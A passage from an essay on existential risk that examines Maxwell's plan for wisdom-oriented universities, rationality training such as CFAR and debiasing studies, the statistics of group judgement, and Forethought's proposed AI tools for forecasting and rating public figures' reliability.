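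To apply the method, people first identify the aim their actions actually serve, which may not be the one they announce. They arrange their aims in a hierarchy, from vague ones that nearly everyone accepts down to specific ones that people dispute. Actions come below the aims, and what people enjoy and suffer as a result comes at the bottom, where observations would be in science. When a policy goes badly, people revise the specific aims, using the vaguer ones as a guide. The hierarchy also helps opponents see where they still agree.

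Maxwell wants academics to follow four rules of problem-solving: state the problem and keep improving the statement, propose and criticize solutions, break hard problems into specialized ones, and keep the specialized work connected to the original problem. He thinks universities are brilliant at specialization but neglect the other three. In *Does Philosophy Matter?*, Maxwell (2023) concedes that some academic work doesn't fit this description, but he thinks the pursuit of knowledge still dominates.

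Under Maxwell's scheme, a university working on climate change would start with the practical problem of how people can keep warm, travel and earn a living without making parts of the planet uninhabitable. Academics would debate possible policies with the public. Maxwell himself favours a carbon tax that rises every year at an announced rate, and a crash programme to end emissions from electricity within twenty years. Engineers would work on storing power and economists on who would bear the cost of the tax, and both would report back to the wider debate.

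Suppose a government introduces the tax. Emissions fall, but rural people who have to drive become poorer, and they vote for a party that promises to repeal it. Maxwell's academics would work back up the hierarchy of aims with these voters, whereas someone who thought only about means might look for a better way to sell the tax. The tax was meant to cut emissions in order to secure a way of life that could last. The drivers may share both aims and object only to the tax. The university could then help them design a version that returns the money to rural households, and could put more research into cheap rural transport. Real voters might still reject the redesigned tax.

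### What would change in a university

Maxwell lists 23 reforms, many of which restate the change of aim for a particular subject. The more concrete ones are these:

- Social scientists would mainly propose and criticize solutions to people's problems, and would gather facts to support that work.
- Natural scientists would debate the aims of research as seriously as they debate theories and evidence, and the public would take part.
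- Children would discuss problems of living, including political ones, in seminars from the age of five.
- Every university would hold a regular symposium on fundamental problems that cut across subjects.
- Academics would write plainly and get professional credit for helping the public understand its problems.
- Scholars would explore possible futures for each country and for humanity.
- Each national university system would run a shadow government with no power, and the world's universities would together run a virtual world government.

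Maxwell admits that the shadow governments don't follow from his main argument, though he thinks they would help. He wants academics to act as a "people's civil service", doing openly for the public what civil servants do in secret for governments. Academics would have just enough power to stay independent.

The debate about research aims has the most direct bearing on existential risk, because scientists who ask whether a discovery is worth making can decide not to make it. Vicente, who supports Maxwell here, considers the objection that research with bad purposes sometimes proves useful, as Margaret Boden argued about cognitive science. He answers that, for military research, avoiding the danger matters more than the lost discoveries. He finds the choice much harder when research will probably do harm but might bring even greater benefits. Some work on dangerous pathogens may be like that,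 and a university that gave it up couldn't stop a laboratory elsewhere from continuing.

### What could take the place of experiments

Physicists can settle many disputes by repeating an experiment until nearly everyone accepts the result. Maxwell wants people to judge policies by what they "enjoy and suffer" under them. This should work reasonably well when the effects are quick and visible and people agree on which effects are bad.

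Judging a policy by what people experience under it works much less well for nuclear deterrence. Maxwell thinks that if countries keep nuclear weapons ready for launch, someone will eventually use them. A supporter of deterrence thinks the same weapons have kept the great powers from fighting. Both want to avoid a nuclear war, and both can explain why nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. A nuclear war would settle the argument, but it might kill most of the people who experienced it. Maxwell also allows people to judge a policy by imagining what they would experience under it, but for an existential catastrophe they would again face Ord's problem of having to act on forecasts.

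People also disagree about what is good. Vicente doubts that they can agree closely enough on what is of value, but thinks they can at least agree on the threats. Maxwell accepts that nobody can prove values to be objective, but thinks a modest agreement is enough to begin with. Richard Vytniorgu, reviewing *Two Great Problems of Learning* (2016), worried that Maxwell had made an idol of civilization, to which people might sacrifice actual individuals. Maxwell replied with five minimal requirements: no periodic slaughter of millions, no brutal dictatorships, no extreme poverty alongside wealth, some respect for other species, and a way of life that can last. Few people would object to any of these, but they would still disagree about questions the list doesn't settle, such as whether to risk a war to remove a dictator.

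### Whether universities have enough influence

Maxwell (2021), in *How Universities have Betrayed Reason and Humanity*, suggests that if universities had adopted the proposals he published in 1984, the world might have confronted global warming long ago, and Britain might not have voted for Brexit. He offers no measurements and admits that the size of the effect is open to question.

Maxwell's historical evidence is the success of the *philosophes*, who he thinks did much to create liberal democracy using only "argument and wit". If a few writers could do that in undemocratic France, he asks, why should today's many academics be powerless? But Voltaire and Diderot worked outside universities. So did the campaigner Greta Thunberg and the protest group Extinction Rebellion, who Maxwell says did more in one year to publicize the climate crisis than universities had done in sixty. These examples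 suggest that reformers can change public opinion without changing universities first, although Thunberg relied heavily on research by university scientists.

Maxwell also imagines that 60% of humanity becomes wise overnight. He expects the wise to demand policies such as nuclear disarmament, free birth control and a democratic world government, and to desert any party that refuses. He thinks this would eventually work in democracies, but he cites a 2016 index that counted only 19 full democracies, and he admits that progress under authoritarian governments would be far harder. He doesn't explain why he chose 60%, and he assumes that wise people would want his policies, though many thoughtful people think a world government would be dangerous. He also says that most educated people already know humanity must solve these problems. If that is true, ignorance of the problems can't be the main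 obstacle.

Steven Yates, who reviewed Maxwell's 1984 book, thought the main obstacle was political. He blamed starvation in Ethiopia on a corrupt government, and saw no reason to think that new aims for academics would help. *In Defence of Seeking Wisdom* (Maxwell 2004) replied that the government had called itself Marxist, so bad ideas had played a part, and that the International Monetary Fund had later pressed dogmatic economic policies on its successor. Maxwell is right that bad ideas can do great damage through politics, but it doesn't follow that rulers would listen to universities with better ones. He claimed only that his reforms might be necessary for a better world, and said they were certainly not sufficient.

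### Why so few have adopted the programme

Maxwell's 1984 book, *From Knowledge to Wisdom*, received admiring reviews, including one in *Nature*, but was out of print by the early 1990s. By 2021 he had published 14 books and about 160 articles, and he could see no effect on universities. F. A. Muller reviewed two of the books under the title *Maxwell's Lonely War* (2004). Friends of Wisdom, the email group Maxwell founded, had 361 members in 2020. Partly under his influence, University College London started a Grand Challenges programme that brings specialists together to work on global problems, but he says it falls short of what he wants.

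Maxwell has several explanations. Academics who believe that their work must contribute to knowledge can ignore criticism of that belief, on the grounds that the criticism contributes no knowledge. Their careers depend on current publication standards, and the most senior have the most to lose. Vice-chancellors don't want to upset governments and donors. He also has some sympathy for people who don't want to change institutions that produce so much reliable knowledge merely on a philosopher's advice.

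That worry deserves more weight than Maxwell gives it. If voters came to see universities as campaigning organizations, they might stop believing academics about vaccines or the climate. Maxwell insists that values must never influence judgements of fact, and that academics should argue with the public without dictating to it. But a department whose main job was promoting solutions would find it hard to report that its own solution had failed.

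Yates also complained that Maxwell had no realistic strategy. Maxwell answered that the only strategy available was to keep explaining the problem until enough academics agreed. He compared himself to someone who discovers that false assumptions in engineering are making bridges collapse, but is told it is Utopian to expect engineers to correct them. But nobody can trace a war to the aims of universities nearly as confidently as engineers can usually trace a bridge's collapse to its cause. Vytniorgu doubted that persuading academics would work, and so far it has not.

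Stephen Leach, reviewing Maxwell's *Science and Enlightenment*, considers the objection that only a world already wise enough not to need this reform could get its universities to adopt it. Maxwell replies by stressing how badly people need the reform, which doesn't show that they can achieve it. Leach prefers to say that the objection may be right, but that people can at least try to become a little wiser. A university could start with the symposium, which Maxwell says would not require radical change to the university's structure. If some universities held one and others didn't, researchers could compare what their students went on to do. Maxwell wrote in 2021 that the symposium did not yet exist, so the nearest evidence comes from courses that teach people to reason.

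## Training people to reason better

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, argued in *Raising the Sanity Waterline* (2009) that particular false beliefs are symptoms of a general weakness in how people think. Talking someone out of one such belief leaves the weakness in place, so he wanted to teach skills that would make many false beliefs untenable at once. He thought that the most basic reasoning skills would fit into a single undergraduate course, and that very few people had them.

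Yudkowsky's main example was religion, which he considers false and harmful. He compared it to a dead canary in a coal mine, since removing the bird does nothing about the gas. He then imagined a teacher who is not allowed to mention or hint at religion. Five years later, researchers check whether this teacher's students have lost their faith more often than students in a control group. His suggestions for what to teach included what counts as evidence, why to prefer simpler explanations, how to resist pressure to conform, and how to give up a belief when the evidence turns against it.

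He called the general level of reasoning in a society its sanity waterline. As it rises, more errors fall below it and can no longer persist. Part of the effect would come from other people. If every scientist had taken the course, he argued, colleagues would either correct a scientist who held an absurd belief or pity him too much to give him a Nobel Prize.

The idea appeals to people who worry about existential risk because the same skills should help with pathogens, AI and dangers nobody has thought of yet. Yudkowsky made the connection the same year in a talk called "Cognitive Biases and Giant Risks", which The New Atlantis (2009) reported. One of his examples was the conjunction fallacy. A pandemic that starts when terrorists steal a virus can't be more likely than a pandemic from any cause, but the extra detail can make the first story more convincing. The magazine's reporter thought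 the example was ridiculous, because people who find a story plausible aren't necessarily calling it probable.

Yudkowsky's choice of religion weakens his case. One of the religious Nobel laureates he named was Robert Aumann, a game theorist who had proved a famous theorem about how rational people should respond to each other's beliefs. If Aumann's faith is a mistake, then someone can master the rules of reasoning in one area and fail to use them in another, and a short course is unlikely to cure that. If it isn't a mistake, whether students lose their religion is a poor test of the course. A better test is also hard to devise. When readers revisited the argument in 2013, under *[SEQ RERUN] Raising the Sanity Waterline*, one pointed out that people who give up homeopathy may just switch to healing crystals, so any list of errors would soon need updating.

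Psychologists call the use of a skill outside the setting where someone learned it "transfer". Yudkowsky's whole argument depends on it.

### What CFAR taught

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an American non-profit organization, began running workshops in 2012. In its fundraising post *Why CFAR?* (2013), it said its long-term goal was to create "people who can and will solve important problems". It wanted these people to be competent, to form accurate beliefs even when tempted not to, and to want to do good. Most participants came for four days. Sabien's *Participant Handbook* (2021) includes classes on breaking goals into their parts, expanding one's comfort zone and noticing vague feelings of unease. Many of the classes are as much about getting things done as about believing true things.

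A technique called Murphyjitsu is typical. *Hammertime Day 10* gives it in four steps:

1. Make a plan.
2. Imagine that the deadline has passed and the plan has failed.
3. If that would shock you, stop, because the plan is probably good enough.
4. If it wouldn't, work out the likeliest cause of the failure, guard against it, and go back to the second step.

Suppose the head of a pathogen laboratory tells her staff to report every accident. She imagines that a year has passed and nobody has reported anything, and realizes that she wouldn't be surprised. The most likely reason is that people fear for their promotions, so she lets them report anonymously. She imagines failure again, and this time suspects that the form is too long. After a few rounds, she would be astonished if the plan failed. The method relies on people being better at intuitively predicting failure than at making plans that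 prevent it.

Trigger-action planning helps people carry out what they have already decided to do. They pick a specific event that is hard to miss and a small action to follow it, then rehearse the two together until the event brings the action to mind. A technician might decide that if she sees a tear in her glove, she will press the alarm before doing anything else. Because she has decided in advance, she does not have to weigh the embarrassment of raising the alarm at the moment she feels it most.

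The second technique rests on a good deal of research. CFAR's entry on *Trigger-Action Planning* cites a review of 94 studies with 8,461 participants, in which plans of this kind improved results by an average of 0.65 standard deviations. This measure, called Cohen's d, is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals' scores are spread. If exam marks average 60 with a standard deviation of 10, a course with a d of 0.65 raises the average to 66.5, and a typical student who took it would beat about 74% of those who didn't. A d of 0.2 is hard to notice without statistics, and a d of 2 would put the typical trained student above about 98% of untrained students.

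Murphyjitsu has less evidence behind it. In its handbook, CFAR grades the technique "firm", the second-highest of its five levels of confidence, because researchers have studied the ideas it draws on. But according to the same entry, there is no formal research on the technique as a whole. CFAR deserves credit for publishing these grades, though a reader could easily take "firm" to mean that the technique itself has been studied.

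CFAR also taught Double Crux, a way of handling disagreements in which two people look for a belief that would change both their minds if it turned out to be false. *Retrospective on teaching rationality workshops* describes a version for discussions with people who have never heard of the technique.

### What changed for the alumni

In *2015 Longitudinal Study*, Keys (2015) compared participants' answers to a CFAR survey shortly before a workshop with their answers about a year later. Of the 196 people who filled in the first survey, 135 filled in the second. They were 27 years old on average.

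Participants reported using better approaches to their projects (d = 0.45), being helped more and hindered less by their emotions (0.41), and being more satisfied with their work (0.36). Overall life satisfaction rose by 0.17. Their incomes and working hours did not detectably change.

Keys found no improvement in the reasoning errors he tested, but the test was weak. To stop people from improving through practice, he gave each question to half the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterwards, so the groups were small. On three of the four errors, the participants as a whole showed no detectable bias in the first place. The fourth question was this puzzle: Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, since either Anne is married and looking at George, or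 she is unmarried and Jack is looking at her. Before the workshop 34% got it right, and afterwards 43% did, a difference that could easily be chance.

The study had no control group because Keys considered it too expensive to find people who wanted to attend and then keep them away for a year. He used other checks instead, such as comparing participants with the normal trend for their age. Conscientiousness normally rises by only about 0.03 standard deviations a year, but theirs rose by 0.24. To test whether satisfied participants were more likely to respond, CFAR followed up with people from two of the workshops until 88% had replied, and the average effect was no smaller.

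These checks make it less likely that the participants would have changed anyway, but they don't rule out that people had only learned what a CFAR graduate ought to say. Keys thought this problem was worst for answers about planning around obstacles and using emotions, because the workshops taught people to value both. Those answers contributed to the two largest effects in the study. CFAR was also running a better test, surveying two friends of each participant before the workshop and about a year later, but it was still collecting their answers when Keys wrote.

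CFAR had run a small randomized trial in 2012, admitting 15 applicants by lot and keeping 17 others as controls. A year later, its staff saw no upward trend in income, happiness or exercise. Keys mentions improvements in emotional stability and in people's confidence that they could solve their problems, but the staff had asked so many questions that they expected some positive results by luck. With 32 people, the trial would have had only about one chance in four of detecting an effect as large as the biggest one in the 2015 study, so it is weak evidence either way. The researchers also interviewed applicants about intellectual topics and tried to score how well they reasoned, but the scores were unreliable and CFAR gave up on them.

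That was a loss, because accurate belief was one of CFAR's three aims and neither study ended up with a good measure of it. Keys acknowledges that the 2015 study did not focus on people's beliefs or their effect on the world. CFAR best measured whether its alumni felt happier and more effective, but being more effective doesn't help someone with bad judgement reduce existential risk.

CFAR's own people became fairly modest about what they had achieved. Anna Salamon, a founder, later wrote about why it "didn't get farther" with an art of rationality that really worked. Sabien's 2021 handbook describes a workshop more as a space to reflect and compare notes than as a place to master established techniques. Sabien also guesses that for most people who only read the book, "not all that much happens". Part of the difficulty was that staff revised the curriculum quickly, mostly on their own impressions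 and feedback. This would tend to preserve classes that people enjoyed, whether or not the classes improved anyone's judgement. It also meant that CFAR was teaching something else by the time a one-year study had finished. CFAR later concentrated on a narrower audience.

### A video game and a racing team

Academic psychologists had better measures than CFAR, but for a long time their results were discouraging. Training often helped people with the kind of problem they had practised on, but not with new kinds unless the training was very long or people knew they were being tested. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Daniel Kahneman, who helped found the study of cognitive biases, was pessimistic about training them away. The worry was that people would correct a bias when prompted but fall back into it otherwise.

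More recent training did better. *Debiasing Decisions: Improved Decision Making With A Single Training Intervention* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) tested a single training session and found large improvements that lasted for months. But the participants knew they were being tested for bias.

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, removed the reminder. They offered one of the same training tools, a detective game about a missing neighbour, to students at a French business school. Players make judgements that invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. After each episode, the game shows them how biased they were and gives them more problems to practise on. The game takes about an hour and a half.

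Before or after playing, each student also worked through a case in an ordinary class, with a different teacher and no hint that it was connected to the game. The case puts the student in charge of a racing team that must decide whether to race on a cold day. The prize money favours racing. A graph of past engine failures shows no clear link with temperature, but comparing it with a second graph, of races without failures, shows that the engine will almost certainly fail in the cold. The case is based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

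Of the 108 students who hadn't yet played the game, 72% chose to race, compared with 59% of the 182 who had. This means about two more students made the better decision for every fifteen trained. The share choosing to race fell by 19% in relative terms, the figure given in the abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* on the journal's website. Some copies of the paper give 29%, which doesn't fit the percentages. The effect was not detectably weaker in students who had played six or seven weeks earlier than in those who had played within the previous 11 days.

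The students chose when to play, so better decision-makers might have signed up for the earlier sessions. Sellier and colleagues looked separately at the 50 students who played within a day before or after the case, who were presumably more alike. Among them, 86% of the untrained students chose to race, compared with 50% of the trained ones. Adjusting for grades and admission-test scores also made little difference to the results. Assigning students at random would have been more convincing, but this is good evidence that training can transfer to a new problem without a reminder. However, the study tested only one decision, and most of the trained students overall still got it wrong.

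### A semester of practice

A longer course produced much larger effects. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, compared 113 American undergraduates in critical thinking classes with 284 in other introductory philosophy classes. The critical thinking teacher covered five rules of reasoning, including these four:

- Don't infer that one thing causes another just because the two go together.
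- Expect an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one, even if nothing has changed.
- Ignore money and effort that you can't get back (sunk costs).
- Compare an option with the best alternative, and don't choose it just because it does some good (opportunity costs).

The teacher introduced each rule with a case so easy that students would state the rule themselves. The case for opportunity costs was a person who may choose one of three envelopes, finds five dollars in the first, and keeps it without looking in the others. Once the students had publicly agreed that this was silly, they spent the rest of the semester on harder cases, mixed together so that nobody could tell in advance which rule applied. When students made a mistake, the teacher asked whether the case was like the envelopes. They also learned rhymes, such as "Causal arguments have holes if they don't have controls".

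The class was based on the idea that people already know the rules of good reasoning but mostly fail to notice when to use them. A student who would never trust a single anecdote about chocolate and acne might judge the death penalty by political loyalty, though both are questions about cause and effect. If that's right, the class was directly teaching transfer, the skill of applying known rules to new problems.

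Bishop and colleagues tested the students by giving them short arguments and asking how much reason each one gave to accept its conclusion, from 1 (none) to 7 (very strong). In one, Moldova passes a law against crime, crime falls by 3% over the next two years, and the conclusion is that the law worked. Lower scores are better. The table gives the average scores. Its last column gives the gap between the two groups 16 months later, in standard deviations, calculated from the averages and spreads that Bishop and colleagues report.

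| Error | Trained: before, after | Others: before, after | d after the course | Gap at 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation taken for cause | 4.3, 2.7 | 4.5, 4.7 | 0.91 | 1.0 |
| Ignoring regression to the mean | 4.5, 2.0 | 4.7, 5.0 | 1.42 | 0.6 |
| Honouring sunk costs | 5.4, 1.4 | 5.5, 5.6 | 2.01 | 1.3 |
| Ignoring opportunity costs | 5.4, 2.2 | 5.4, 5.7 | 1.35 | 1.5 |

(Bishop and colleagues put the 16-month effects at 0.83 to 1.06, but those figures come from an analysis of all three tests together.) The fifth rule was about the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely. Nearly everyone answered that question well from the start, so the class could hardly improve their scores.

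These effects stand out from earlier results. Bishop and colleagues report that successful training in earlier studies usually had a d of about 0.5, measured no more than a few weeks later. Classroom teaching about sunk costs had a d of 0.36, and lessons in drawing causal diagrams had almost no effect at first and a d of 0.33 after a week.

There are good reasons to expect a smaller effect elsewhere. Students chose their own classes, though that doesn't easily explain why two groups that began level ended so far apart. Only 94 people answered after 16 months, and 28 of them had taken the critical thinking classes, a quarter of the original group. The students who still cared about reasoning may have been the most likely to reply. The test had only one question for each error. The later questions were new, but they had the same format and came from the same researchers, one of whom had taught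 the class, so a student who remembered it could easily recognize what the researchers were looking for.

Bishop's students learned a great deal and used it on a test that resembled the class, while Sellier's students showed less change on a problem that didn't resemble their training. A natural next study would combine the long course with the hidden test. If the large effects survived, Yudkowsky's argument would look much stronger. Bishop and colleagues think the course probably works partly because it includes a whole semester of practice and feedback, so raising the waterline of an entire country this way would be expensive.

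### Whether a little training does harm

Some people fear that training in reasoning will mostly teach people to defend what they already believe. Yudkowsky warned in 2007 that people who learn a list of biases can use it to dismiss every argument they dislike without applying it to their own. People who used their training this way might agree on less than untrained people do, which could make it harder for countries to act together against a common danger.

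In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2013), Dan Kahan and colleagues found that skill with numbers pushed liberals and conservatives further apart on gun control. They gave about 1,100 Americans a table of figures that was easy to misread. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers read it more accurately. When it was about gun control, they did better mainly if the right answer suited their politics. Other researchers have had mixed success in repeating the result. The study also measured skill that people already had, not the effect of training. Bishop and colleagues mention studies in which professional philosophers, despite their extensive training in argument, showed much the same biases as other people.

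The training experiments are more reassuring. In the racing case, students had to justify their decision in writing. If the game had taught them to argue better for whatever they wanted to do, trained students should have given more arguments for racing than untrained students. They gave fewer, 1.45 on average against 2.07, and were less confident in their decisions. They also scored lower on a measure of bias blind spot, the belief that other people are more biased than oneself, which is close to the fault Yudkowsky described. However, Sellier and colleagues note that the students may have written their reasons to fit a choice they had already made.

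Another possible harm is that training makes people doubt everything. Bishop and colleagues checked for this by including two reasonably good arguments. Just after the course, trained students rated the better one 5.9 out of 7, while untrained students rated it 6.1. The training had made students at most slightly more sceptical of sound arguments.

Neither training study tested people on questions that touched their politics, which is where Kahan's participants went wrong. The studies used questions about a racing engine and a Moldovan crime law, and nobody's identity depends on those. Until someone tests political questions, the fear seems reasonable for short courses that give people a list of biases. It seems less reasonable for training that makes people find their own mistakes, as both the game and the class did.

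### Decisions about catastrophe

None of these experiments measured how participants made decisions about a catastrophic risk. Sellier, Morewedge and Scopelliti (2024), in *Training to reduce cognitive bias may improve decision making after all*, say that some of the clearest examples of harmful bias come from military operations, and players of the game learn how analysts convinced themselves that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. It is therefore reasonable to think that better reasoning could matter for catastrophic risks, though how much would depend on the decision.

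Bishop's class had its largest immediate effect on reasoning about sunk costs. Suppose a minister has spent ten billion on a laboratory for dangerous pathogens and now learns that it can't be made safe. If she keeps it open because she can't bear to waste the money, a good course might change her mind. But if she understands that the money is gone and keeps the laboratory open because closing it would end her career, she has made no error about sunk costs for the course to correct.

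The rule about causes has a different problem, which is that it can't settle some disputes. In the dispute over nuclear deterrence, Bishop's students would rightly ask for a control group, and there isn't one. They therefore shouldn't be sure that deterrence has kept the peace, but the rule gives them no reason to think it hasn't. A government still has to decide what to do with its missiles. Good reasoning about existential risk often ends in this kind of uncertainty, and careful people can disagree.

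Training people to consider opportunity costs looks more promising. A foundation might pay for asteroid defence because it does some good, without asking what the same money could do about engineered pandemics, which Ord thinks are hundreds of times more likely to destroy humanity's future this century than all natural risks together. Few people make such decisions, and they have time to think and may have no strong reason to prefer the worse answer. If training in reasoning reduces existential risk at all, it could well do so through choices like this one. Researchers could test this by training some grant-makers and comparing how they and untrained colleagues divide an imaginary budget.

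A skill learned in a classroom is much harder to use in a crisis. The business students read their case in comfort and had nothing to lose, unlike Savitsky aboard the B-59.

People also rarely make such decisions alone. Before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the rocket boosters argued against flying in the cold, and their managers overruled them. Training the engineers would not have helped, because they had already seen the danger. The racing figures give a rough idea of how much the rules for making a decision can matter. Suppose three people must all consent before the team races, as three officers had to on the B-59, and each makes mistakes independently at the rate Sellier and colleagues found. Three untrained people would all agree to race about 38% of the time and three trained people about 20%, compared with 59% for a single trained person. In this example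 the rule helps more than the training, and the two together help most. But the rule would also stop some races that ought to go ahead, and colleagues who have read the same report and answer to the same boss seldom make independent mistakes.

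## Tools for reasoning together

Requiring unanimity helped in the racing example, but a majority vote would have made matters worse. Trained students chose to race 59% of the time, so a majority of three voting independently would choose to race 63% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 97% of the time. Majority voting magnifies whatever tendency the members already have, so it can also improve decisions. If each of the 101 were right 60% of the time, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. Condorcet, one of Maxwell's *philosophes*, published the mathematics of this effect in 1785.

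Groups can also pool estimates. Suppose a government asks 100 advisers how many people have caught a new virus, and each adviser's error has a standard deviation of 20,000. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the error of the average has a standard deviation of only 2,000 (20,000 divided by the square root of 100). But suppose all the advisers have read the same faulty report, so that each one's error has a shared part, with a standard deviation of 10,000, and a personal part, with a standard deviation of about 17,300 (the squares add, so the total is still 20,000). Averaging shrinks the personal part to about 1,700 but leaves the shared part unchanged, so the average is typically off by slightly more than 10,000. Four advisers who hadn't read the report, and whose errors were independent, would do slightly better.

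In general, if n people's errors each have a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the error of their average has a standard deviation of

σ·√(ρ + (1−ρ)/n)

In the example, ρ is 0.25, so σ√ρ is 10,000. The result can't fall below that, however many advisers the government adds. The government would do better to find a few people who know something different.

### Protection against many risks at once

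In *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yang and Sandberg (2023) argue that better group judgement would protect humanity against many dangers at once. They define collective intelligence as a group's ability to handle a wide variety of problems, often better than its members could alone. In a pandemic, for example, millions of people have to change how they live, scientists have to share what they find, and governments have to make policy. Yang and Sandberg compare a society to a tightrope walker. Giving the walker a balancing pole, which helps against any disturbance, is more useful than trying to prevent every gust of wind.

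Researchers often describe failures to deal with global risks as coordination problems, in which a few players with fixed options all do badly by pursuing their own interests. Yang and Sandberg think this is too narrow, because it draws attention to the harm groups do and away from what they can achieve, such as working out things that none of their members knew.

Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which small teams did a range of tasks, including brainstorming, negotiation and mathematics. Teams that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in performance. How members interacted mattered more than how clever they were. In the better teams, people shared the talking fairly evenly and were good at reading social cues. Groups also did better when members had different knowledge and ways of thinking. Letting people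 influence each other helped in some experiments and hurt in others.

These teams are very different from a cabinet in a crisis. The 43% measures how consistently teams perform across tasks, not how much anyone can improve them, and Yang and Sandberg acknowledge that there is no known method for building a good group. The comparison to a balancing pole is also slightly too favorable, because a research team that pools its knowledge better might use it to design a more dangerous virus. The protection depends on what the group is trying to do.

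Some improvements look easy to make, though. One method, called "surprisingly popular", asks people for their own answer and their guess at what others will answer. Suppose 30% of a laboratory's staff think a seal is about to fail, but the staff's average guess was that only 10% would think so. The warning is more popular than people predicted, which suggests that the 30% know something the others don't. People who know a little-known fact can usually also predict that most others will get it wrong. In an ordinary vote, the warning would have lost. The method could still go wrong if the 30% had all heard the same groundless rumour.

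### Forethought's programme

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, wants to use AI to improve group judgement. Its *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describes epistemic tools, which help people predict what is coming and decide what to believe, and coordination tools, which help them reach agreements and check that others are keeping them. It also covers tools for particular dangers, such as systems that stop people from synthesizing new pandemic viruses.

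Lukas Finnveden argued in *Project ideas* (2024) that nobody knows whether AI will help answer hard questions about advanced AI before it gains the capabilities that cause the problems. He was replying to people who say the questions can wait for that help. Forethought thinks people can influence which comes first. Suppose that in 20 months AI will make it easy to design a pandemic virus, but a good screening system won't be ready for 24. Speeding up the screening system by six months would remove the dangerous gap. If the gap were two years, the same effort would only shorten it.

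People could speed up a tool's development by collecting the data developers need to train it, creating tests of its quality, building a good interface, or persuading AI companies to give it computing power. Forethought expects such work to speed up tools that companies already want to build by only weeks or months, but neglected ones by perhaps years. It also favors this work because a small team can start without anyone's permission, whereas delaying a dangerous technology may require wide agreement. In 2025 it guessed that about 30% of people working on existential risk should already be doing this.

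The argument has merit because it offers a method that might work within a few years, which reformers who want wisdom to catch up with power have rarely had. But an early tool reduces the danger only if the right people use it, and governments may not adopt software sooner just because developers finish it sooner. Work on useful applications could also speed up AI in general, a possibility that Forethought discusses in an appendix.

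Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) introduces a series of proposals for specific tools. In one of them, a person facing a decision asks for a "deep briefing". The software first asks what matters to the person and reads any relevant emails and files. It then looks for precedents, works out who would gain or lose from each option, and checks the options for weaknesses. Finally, it produces a short brief that sets out the main trade-offs and marks how certain each point is. The reader can expand any part of the brief, or change an assumption and run the analysis again.

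A related tool, the "guardian angel", would run in the background and warn people who were about to do something they might regret. Arkhipov did much the same for Savitsky aboard the B-59. Software on the submarine could also have questioned the captain's reasoning, but without radio contact it would have had no more information than he did about whether war had begun.

Forethought expects people to check the analysis, at least at first. That may be hard for those who need the analysis most, such as a minister who asks for a briefing because she is overwhelmed. In *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI*, Lahlou (2025) argues that rules requiring human oversight of algorithms fail when officials lack the time or attention to examine complex systems.

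### One tool from input to output

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) includes a tool that rates public figures on the reliability of their past statements. Here is how it might work for an imaginary health minister:

1. The software collects her public statements, say 4,000 of them.
2. It samples 300, records their dates, and sorts them into 180 factual claims, 70 predictions and 50 promises.
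3. A language model compares the factual claims with primary sources, the predictions with later events, and the promises with what she did.
4. The software combines the scores. Someone reading about the minister online sees that 95% of her factual claims were correct, 40% of her predictions came true, and she kept 80% of her promises. The reader can look at the individual statements and adjust the scoring.

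One of the factual claims is "Our laboratories have had no serious accidents since 2020." The model checks it against the laboratories' own reports and marks it correct. But if technicians have been hiding torn gloves, the reports are wrong, and the minister can now cite a good rating.

The predictions are harder to score. "The virus should be more or less gone by spring" could mean several things, and Forethought's best guess is to average the scores for the plausible readings. Even then, a score of 40% could be very good or very bad, depending on how difficult the predictions were. The blogger Scott Alexander points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that a perfect record of predicting sunrises is unimpressive, so forecasters have to be compared with each other. A minister who chooses what to predict could also raise her score by sticking to the obvious and deleting her failures,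 so Forethought would track who says interesting things and who deletes old statements.

These measures don't solve the problem that, when disasters are rare, the worse adviser can easily have the better track record. Suppose one adviser says every year that there is a 1% chance of a terrible pandemic, and another says there is no chance at all. Even if the first adviser is right, there is an 82% chance that 20 years will pass without a pandemic, and the second will then have the better record. If the disaster is human extinction, nobody will be left afterwards to correct that record.

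Forethought estimates that assessing one person would cost between a few cents and a few hundred dollars, and many readers could share the result. It worries less about cost than about people not caring enough to use the tool, and about those with bad ratings suing its makers or launching rival tools. Forethought's main answer is to make the scoring method public so that anyone can audit it.

Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from changing what people say in the first place. Suppose a lie gains a politician 10 points, being caught loses them 30, and the chance of being caught is 20%. On average, the lie gains 4 points. If the tool doubles the chance of being caught, the lie loses 2 points on average. Forethought hopes that enough changes like this could move a society from a state where lying is normal to one where it rarely benefits the liar. But if voters hardly mind being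 lied to, so that being caught loses the politician only 5 points, the lie still gains 8 with the tool in place. A commenter on Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* similarly suggested that most of the work may be getting people to want accurate beliefs. People who feel threatened often use beliefs to show which side they are on.

### What a tie with professional forecasters means

Forecasting has some of the best evidence of any part of this programme, because forecasts can be checked against what happens. Crowds already forecast well in many areas. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, so those given a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. However, the forecasts were systematically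 biased in some highly consequential areas.

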